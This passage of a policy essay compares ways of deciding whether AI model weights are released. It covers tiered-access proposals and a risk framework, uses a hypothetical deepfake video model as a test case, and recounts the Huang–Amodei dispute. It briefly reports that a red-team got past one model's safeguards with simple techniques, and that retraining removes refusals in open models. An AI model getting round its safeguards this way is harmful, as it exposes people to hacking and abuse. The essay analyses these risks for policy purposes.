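| The developer with an outside auditor | Whatever the developer lets the auditor examine | The auditor wants repeat business from the developer | Critics can check a published audit, but the developer can ignore it |
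| A regulator that can refuse | What the law makes developers submit, and complaints from victims | It takes the blame for a disaster, but rarely for a useful model that nobody got to use | A court can overturn a refusal, but nobody can undo an approval once the weights are out |
| A standards body that sets tiers | Evidence from many models, but little about any one of them | Companies that supply its experts may favour their own products | It can revise the tiers, usually slowly |

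The developer knows the most about its model but doesn't have to share what it knows. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills when it came out, but Z.AI had reported no results of its own on hacking benchmarks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar complaint in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might and tested the result. Within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

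When developers decide separately, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose ten companies each hold a similar model that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A single regulator with the same error rate would wrongly approve publication 10 per cent of the time, though its mistakes would apply to all ten companies.

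An auditor can catch a developer's mistakes if it has enough access to the model. Tse and colleagues say auditors of open models need full access to the weights and internal states, because the main danger is that someone will modify the models. But if an auditor can only report its findings, the developer still decides whether to publish the weights.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) describe developers as fast but unverified, and regulators as authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body that would publish the criteria and required evidence for each tier of access, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet. Such a body can't stop a release unless lawmakers or the sites that host model weights adopt its tiers.

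These arrangements can work together. A standards body could write the test, the developer could run it, and an auditor could repeat the most important part. A regulator would then need the power to block publication only for the few most dangerous models. This division suits image and video models quite well, because small teams make many of them and a regulator could hardly examine each one.

### The tiers in *Beyond the Binary*

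CFG proposes that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they open a model, and that how open the model can be should depend on what they demonstrate. Its July 2025 report, reissued in February 2026, describes four levels of access.

| Level | Who gets what | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model | The risk is low under a credible standard |
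| Verified download | Approved researchers get the weights | The model exceeds a safety threshold but offers clear scientific benefit |
| Sandbox | Researchers experiment with the model without getting the weights | Researchers need to study the model, but handing over the files is too risky |
| No release | Nobody outside gets access | No safe form of release exists |

A developer could justify a level by writing a safety case, a structured argument that makes precise claims about safety, gives evidence for each and explains why the evidence is sufficient. CFG wants government AI safety institutes to develop the tests and thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It considers formal international standards too slow to keep up with the technology, so the institutes would have to provide interim standards.

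The verified level is based on how medical research controls access to data. UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American genetic database, check who researchers are and hold them to security rules. But a recipient can leak a model's weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. CFG also recommends safeguards inside the weights, including training that resists tampering, unlearning, and encryption that lets only authorised users modify a model, though it admits these are early-stage and uncertain.

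CFG gives no numerical thresholds. A developer that reads the report learns what kind of argument to make, but not how much risk would move its model from one level to the next.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The framework that Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published with Z.AI in November 2026 offers a more detailed method. Tse and colleagues assess a release on four dimensions:

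- **Deployment environment (E):** where and how people will run the model, and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source (T):** who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and computing power as a developer.
- **Enabling capability (C):** what the model makes possible once its safeguards are gone.
- **Societal resilience (R):** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

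A release crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a year if defences improve, or unacceptable in a country without any. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgment instead of a separate pass mark for each dimension.

The framework sets a stricter margin for open weights for two reasons. A hosted model's developer can assess it as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place, while an open model's developer has to assume that a well-resourced group will retrain it. Publication also exposes the model to every kind of user at once, so one professional team can strip the safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves. An ability that would be tolerable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous to publish. To use invented figures, if a hosted model could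 safely score up to 60 on a test of hazardous ability, an open one might have to stay below 40. The framework doesn't specify how large the gap should be.

The developer uses the answer to put the model in a green, yellow or red zone, meaning full release, restricted or staged release, or suspension. Tse and colleagues recommend risk committees and outside scrutiny, and say that oversight in practice happens at hosting platforms, but they name nobody who could overrule a developer that chose green. They also leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model to do harm.

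The framework cites Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. A month after the weights came out, Anthropic published a much less favourable assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They acknowledge that the model can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so an independent laboratory should repeat the test. Stronger refusals might not have helped much, since users can retrain an open model to stop refusing. But the episode shows that a developer can follow sensible steps and still reach a conclusion that outsiders dispute after the weights are public.

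### One video model, two tests

Suppose a company has trained a model that turns a single photograph of a person into a ten-second video in which the person stays recognisable. The company removed most explicit videos from the training data but missed some. Another company published a model of similar overall quality six months ago.

CFG's approach requires the company to show that the risks are under control. It can't rely on the filter, because the training data still contains explicit material and fine-tuning usually restores a missing ability easily in image models. Without other evidence, the safety case fails. The model might qualify for verified download if it has clear scientific value, for instance to researchers who build deepfake detectors. Film-makers would have to use a hosted version.

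The company would have to borrow the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, which covers only general-purpose models near the frontier. Applying it might produce the following assessment.

| Dimension | The invented model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | It runs on a home computer, where nobody can check requests | Raises the risk |
| Threat source | One skilled person can retrain it and share the result with thousands | Raises the risk |
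| Enabling capability | After retraining, it makes sexual videos of anyone whose photograph is online | Raises the risk |
| Societal resilience | Platforms can remove public copies, but not clips in private chats | Absorbs little of the harm |

This points to the yellow zone, because full release requires the risk to stay broadly acceptable even if someone retrains the model maliciously. The model crosses none of the red lines, which concern hacking, biological and chemical threats, mass persuasion and loss of control. But Tse and colleagues say a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. The older model therefore points towards green.

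Both tests lead the company to examine what the model can do after hostile retraining, and both allow intermediate options between full release and none. They differ mainly in how they treat the older model. CFG gives no rule for taking a rival's release into account, while the other framework makes the comparison central but doesn't say what to do when the comparison and the overall level of harm point to different decisions.

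To resolve that conflict, the company would need to know how many abusers would otherwise have used the older model. Suppose 2,000 people would use the new one to make sexual fakes, each targeting three victims. If 95 per cent of them would otherwise have used the older model, publication adds 300 victims. If only 60 per cent would have, it adds 2,400. Nobody has measured this share for any video model. Even if somebody did, neither test specifies how many additional victims would be too many.

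On these facts, the company should keep the model hosted for now. "Similar overall quality" doesn't show that the older model is equally good at animating a single photograph, the ability that exposes private individuals. The company could compare the two models directly, using clothed pictures of adult volunteers and a lawful stand-in for explicit content. If the new model were no better at likenesses and no easier to retrain, there would be much less reason to withhold its weights.

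### Can thresholds for hacking and biology protect individuals?

Hacking ability is relatively easy to measure. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier, and AISI reached a similar result on its short tasks. A regulator could use such measurements to require, for example, that defenders get six months with a new hacking ability before anyone publishes a model that has it. Biological risk is harder to measure, but a single attack could kill a great many people, so even a small increase in its probability may justify keeping a model closed.

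The harm from fake intimate images comes from thousands of separate cases, none of which requires a frontier model. A threshold based on distance from the frontier would therefore miss most of it. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier. Toh and Jain rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, and assign it the highest tier that any of these indicates. Their main tests for dangerous capability cover biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and self-replication. A small image-to-video model could pass all of these tests and still work very well for making fake intimate videos of a classmate.

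The framework's examples of resilience include teaching people to recognise misinformation, better cybersecurity and checks on DNA orders. Resilience also means something different here, because none of these helps a woman whose colleagues already know that the video is fake.

The methods transfer to video models better than the thresholds do. Developers of video models can run retraining attacks and compare the results with existing models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A threshold for personal harm could then combine how often acquaintances recognise a volunteer in a clip made from one photograph with how many hours of retraining it takes to restore a removed ability. The EU's ban on nudification tools comes closer to this than either framework because it depends on whether forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold either.

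### The case against precaution

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) criticises such tests, arguing that regulators and companies define safety by what closed developers can do. A company that hosts its model can monitor customers and suspend accounts to meet a licence condition or limit its liability. An open developer can't, so a rule that looks neutral puts it at a disadvantage. Exemptions for small models don't solve this, because an open developer faces uncertain liability once its model improves enough to exceed the limit.

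The article's second argument is that society doesn't restrict speech, electricity or the web on the basis of speculation, and shouldn't treat AI differently. Risk depends on how likely and how severe a harm is, but also on how confident anyone can be in those estimates. The article recommends permitting powerful open models by default and restricting one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce in a less burdensome way. Others can often reduce the risk. For example, banks can block payments, social networks can remove posts and laboratories can refuse orders for dangerous materials.

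Precaution also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. If the best models stay closed, hospitals, small firms and public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies, without being able to inspect or adapt them. The article calls this "digital feudalism". It points to more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama as a sign of what people do when they have the weights.

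*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. But she also led a 2023 paper that advised against unrestricted release of the most capable models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities.

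The argument about unequal rules is persuasive, and a good reason to judge open developers on what they do before release. Demanding confident evidence works less well when a decision is irreversible, because by the time harm provides that evidence, the decision can't be changed. The article's August 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages" also looks wrong now, at least for hacking.

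The evidence of abuse involving intimate images is already strong, but it is still uncertain how much abuse developers would prevent by withholding the next model. The article accepts restrictions on technology designed for unlawful misuse, which would cover undressing adapters. It would also accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision. That is the second of the four deciders, and it would be a large improvement on current practice for video models.

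### Huang and Amodei

In the summer of 2026, this became a public dispute between Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones, triggered the dispute.

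Huang's first post on X, on 24 July, shared the letter defending open weights (Lichtenberg, 2026). The letter concedes that nobody can control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it says closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many more people find faults and build defences. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter. OpenAI was among them, although two days before the letter Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as Anthropic's ally in warning Washington about powerful open models.

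Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever advocating a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on companies that copy closed models by training on their output at industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

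He agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly make a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Testing before release should settle such questions.

The next day, Huang defended open models as essential to adopting AI safely and securely across the economy, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (2026) reports that he questioned Amodei's warnings in person there in the autumn.

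Both companies stood to profit from the policies they supported. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models increases chip sales. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that Nvidia doesn't want to depend on a few large customers that could design their own chips. Nvidia was also discussing a $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

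Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open models compete with them on price. One critic quoted by The Next Web said open weights conflict with the company's "corporate economic strategy". Amodei answered that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal", and a ban would have served that purpose better than the tests he proposed. Still, large closed developers already run such tests and could afford them more easily than most open developers. His proposal on chips would also cost Nvidia sales in China. These commercial interests don't make either man wrong, but they are a good reason not to let either company write the test.

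Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive in November and left the board. Lambert expects much of the company's funding for open models to end, although its financial reasons for supporting them remain.

Neither the letter nor Amodei's statement mentions intimate images, even though the letter's signatories include Black Forest Labs, Runway, Bria and Resemble AI, which make image, video or voice generators. Amodei's tests would cover hacking, biology and the model's own alignment, and would not apply to less capable models. The letter asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Under either proposal, the company with the hypothetical video model could publish it without showing anyone a test result.
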